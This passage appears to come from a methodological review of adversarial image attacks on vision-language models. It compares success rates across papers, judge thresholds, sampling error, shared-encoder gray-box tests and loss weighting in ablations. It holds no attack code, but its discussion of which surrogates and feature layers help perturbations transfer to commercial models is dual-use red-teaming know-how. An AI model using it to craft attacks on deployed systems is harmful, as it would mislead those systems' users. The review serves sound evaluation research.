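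The disagreement is much wider at 8/255, where Li and colleagues report 82% success on GPT-4o and Wang and colleagues report 4%. Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps instead of 300. The success criterion could account for most of the remaining gap, because only 12% of the images behind the 82% figure led GPT-4o to mention every keyword of the target.

Results for the same baseline also differ between papers. AdvDiffVLM, an attack that generates its images with a diffusion model, scored 2% on GPT-4o in the M-Attack paper at a threshold of 0.3, and 29.1% in the PRAF-Attack paper at 0.5. The 0.5 threshold is stricter and can only lower the score, so the two teams must have run the attack differently or used images that were not equally easy to attack.

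### Judge thresholds

Both papers that use numerical thresholds give the judge the same instructions. A score between 0.3 and 0.5 means two descriptions share a general theme, and a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means they share a subject but differ in perspective or detail. A threshold of 0.3 therefore counts some answers as successes even though they never name the target's subject.

The table shows how Wang and colleagues' results on GPT-5.4 change with the threshold. Each column covers the same 1,000 pairs.

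| Attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| MPCAttack | 38.3% | 19.6% | 13.9% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |

PRAF-Attack leads throughout. Between 0.5 and 0.8, its lead over MPCAttack shrinks from 22.5 to 10.8 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates grows from 1.6 to 2.6. Wang and colleagues interpret the growing ratio as a sign of stronger semantic alignment.

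However, a general rise in scores would produce the same pattern. Suppose two attacks have bell-shaped score distributions with means of 0.5 and 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, they succeed on 50% and 31% of images, a ratio of 1.6. At 0.8, they succeed on 6.7% and 2.3%, a ratio of 2.9, even though the distributions differ only in their means. A general rise in scores could also explain FOA-Attack's growing relative lead over M-Attack.

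When two attacks have similar results, which one ranks higher can depend on the threshold. On GPT-4o, MPCAttack beats M-Attack-V2 by 87.9% to 83.9% at a threshold of 0.5 but trails it by 38.3% to 39.5% at 0.8.

Scores that equal the threshold are a less visible problem. In the large M-Attack test, the success rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical for every model and attack, and so are those at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge evidently gives only a few round scores. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o drops by 21.5 points when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If most of the images responsible for that drop scored exactly 0.5, the rate at 0.5 could change by about as much depending on whether the code counts a score equal to the threshold as a success.

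Average similarity avoids the threshold altogether. On GPT-5.4 it was 0.255 for M-Attack, 0.353 for MPCAttack and 0.494 for PRAF-Attack.

### Sampling error

For a success rate p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side. At 69% with 100 pairs, that is 1.96 · √(0.69 · 0.31 / 100) = 0.09, or 9 points. With 1,000 pairs it would be about 3 points. For the gap between two independently measured rates, the two margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

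| Comparison | Rates | Answers per rate | Gap and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack with and without layer selection, GPT-5.4 | 69% and 36% | 100 | 33 ± 13 |
| SGHA-Attack and M-Attack, GPT-4o | 79% and 47% | 100 | 32 ± 13 |
| SGHA-Attack's text and anchor terms, with and without intermediate features, LLaVA | 96.2% and 66.1% | 1,000 | 30 ± 3 |
| PRAF-Attack and MPCAttack, GPT-5.4 | 60.8% and 38.3% | 1,000 | 22.5 ± 4 |
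| PRAF-Attack and MPCAttack, Claude 4.6 | 69.2% and 67.1% | 1,000 | 2 ± 4 |
| PRAF-Attack with mixed tokens and with patch tokens only, four open models | 93.75% and 91.75% | 400 | 2 ± 4 |

The first four gaps are far too large to be chance. The last two could easily be zero.

The margin in the last row is probably too small, because the 400 answers come from 100 pairs shown to four models, and a pair that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the others. The full PRAF-Attack scored 5 to 8 points higher in the 100-pair ablation than in the main test on all five models that appear in both, which suggests that the ablation happened to use easy pairs. Comparing a rate from an ablation with one from a main table is therefore unreliable, even within one paper.

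On the other hand, testing two versions on the same pairs makes their difference more precise than the formula implies. The gain in precision depends on how often the two versions disagree. In the last row, one version succeeded 375 times and the other 367. If they disagreed on only eight answers, all in favor of the first, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If they disagreed on 30 answers, split 19 to 11, a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements. Publishing the outcome for each pair would settle such cases.

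### Shared encoders

According to Zhang and colleagues, most encoder-based attacks assume that the victim uses the surrogate's encoder or a very similar one. Tests under this assumption measure gray-box success. Any change the attack makes to the surrogate's features also appears in the victim's, so the attack can exploit features peculiar to that encoder as well as it can exploit features that many encoders share.

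Testing on a model that shares the surrogate's encoder favors losses deep in the encoder, close to the features the projector reads. As an invented example, suppose a loss on a middle block changes those features by 0.6 on the surrogate, and half of that change carries over to an unfamiliar encoder. A loss on a late block changes them by 0.9, but only a fifth carries over. The late loss has the larger effect when the encoder is shared (0.9 against 0.6), but the smaller effect when it is unfamiliar (0.18 against 0.30). ILA showed the same pattern on image classifiers, where the best layer for fooling the surrogate came later than the best layer for transfer.

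The SGHA-Attack results on open models are among the strongest evidence for attacking intermediate blocks, but they probably come from a gray-box setting, in which the surrogate is the victim's own encoder. The AttackVLM baseline's high score on LLaVA suggests this, and it can be checked further against the IPGA tests, which did use the victim's encoder as the surrogate. The table shows how much AttackVLM raised the CLIP score over unaltered images in each test, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

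| Test of AttackVLM | Surrogate | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Public CLIP and BLIP models | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| SGHA-Attack paper | Not named | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| IPGA paper | The victim's own encoder | +0.29 | +0.24 |

The SGHA-Attack numbers closely match the IPGA ones, so the surrogate was very likely the victim's encoder or a closely related one. Readers should be able to check this directly in the code that Wang and colleagues published.

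The ranking of the baselines depends on which models are attacked. AttackVLM beat M-Attack on all six open models, including BLIP-2, where it reached 82.8% and M-Attack 9.9%. M-Attack's best result on an open model was 23.1% on UniDiffuser, the only one whose encoder is among M-Attack's usual surrogates. On GPT-4o at 16/255, however, M-Attack reached 47% and AttackVLM 0%. A comparison on open models alone would therefore have favored AttackVLM, even though it transferred worse to GPT-4o.

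The surrogate and victim can also have similar but not identical encoders. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, while LLaVA-NeXT uses the 336-pixel version, which has different weights. Both SGHA-Attack and AttackVLM did much worse on LLaVA-NeXT than on LLaVA. If the surrogate was the same for both victims, its imperfect match with LLaVA-NeXT's encoder may explain part of the drop, although LLaVA-NeXT also has a much larger language model.

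Using a surrogate from the same model family as the target also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues added DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B as surrogates, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2, like M-Attack, gained most on InternVL3-78B, by 19 and 11 points respectively. The two InternVL models may not have the same encoder, however.

When both attacks used the same surrogates, PRAF-Attack's average lead over M-Attack on the six open models also fell from 31 points to 20. Wang and colleagues did not equalize the surrogates for the commercial models, so PRAF-Attack's 38-point lead over M-Attack on GPT-5.4 partly reflects its better surrogates. Its 22.5-point lead over MPCAttack is a fairer comparison because both used the same surrogates.

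Results from two gray-box tests can also differ. In the original VT-Attack experiments, the CLIP similarity between the photograph and LLaVA's caption fell from 0.319 to 0.203. When Zhang and colleagues ran VT-Attack on CLIP ViT-L/14 at the same budget, it fell only from 0.315 to 0.303. They used 100 steps instead of 1,000, different photographs, and possibly a different version of LLaVA.

### Added and moved losses

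To compare two stages, a researcher would compute the same loss at each and change nothing else. Most ablations instead keep the pooled loss and add a term at a new stage. This makes sense for building a strong attack, but it measures only what the new term adds to the others. For example, SGHA-Attack's projected class tokens helped a lot when added to the text loss alone, but hardly at all once the anchor pictures were in place.

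The methods also weight their loss terms differently, which makes their results harder to compare. PRAF-Attack gives the pooled loss a weight of 1. At each of three selected layers, it gives the class token a weight of 0.5 and the patch tokens 1.5, so the intermediate terms have a total weight of 6. For SGHA-Attack on ViT-B/32, the two terms at the encoder's output have a total weight of 2, while the intermediate image features have 1.5 · (1 + 0.7) · 3 = 7.65. FOA-Attack gives its pooled loss a weight of 1 and its last-layer patch loss 0.2. When PRAF-Attack beats FOA-Attack, the two therefore differ both in the depth of the features they use and in the nominal weight on those features, which is 30 times larger in PRAF-Attack (6 versus 0.2).

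Nominal weights alone don't determine how much each loss influences the attack either, because PGD's steps also depend on the losses' gradients. Suppose the pooled loss has a gradient of 0.5 at one pixel and the intermediate loss has a gradient of −0.2. With both weights set to 1, the sum is 0.3. PGD uses only the sign, so the pixel moves exactly as it would under the pooled loss alone. If the intermediate loss's weight is raised to 3, the sum is −0.1 and the pixel moves the other way.

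If a loss term added to the pooled loss has small gradients, it hardly affects the attack's steps, so the stage it targets can look useless. If its gradients are large, it may in effect replace the pooled loss, even though it is listed as an addition in the ablation. Dividing each gradient by its own length before adding them would make the weights comparable across stages. Running the attack with each loss alone would avoid the problem.

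The table lists the main comparisons that bear on the choice of stage.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Added or moved | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack, token test | Class or patch tokens | Cosine loss, victim, budget | Moved | Yes |
| VT-Attack, separate losses | Pooled loss or patch-token losses | Victims, budget, steps | Moved, but the form of the loss also changed | Yes |
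| Hu and colleagues, layer test | Middle, last or all layers | Loss, surrogate, victims | Moved | For some victims |
| GDA, loss terms (Zhang and colleagues) | Pooled and noun-phrase terms | Surrogate, token loss | Added | LLaVA yes, Qwen2.5-VL no |
| FOA-Attack, ablation | Patch-token or pooled term | Surrogates, crops | Removed; number of attempts unclear | Undisclosed |
| SGHA-Attack, ablation (Wang and colleagues) | Intermediate features | Sentence, anchor pictures | Added | Very likely |
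| PRAF-Attack, ablation (Wang and colleagues) | Layer selection | Surrogates, budget | Removed; replacement unclear | Not for most open victims; undisclosed for commercial ones |
| InstructTA on BLIP-2 | Pooled output, Q-Former output or both | Encoder, victim, budget | Moved and added | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues on Bard | Image embedding or output text | Optimizer, budget | Moved, but the surrogates also changed | Undisclosed |

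Only the layer test by Hu and colleagues both applies the same loss at different layers and includes victim models whose encoders were not used to craft the attack. Its last-layer figures for ViT-B/16 may contain a copying error.
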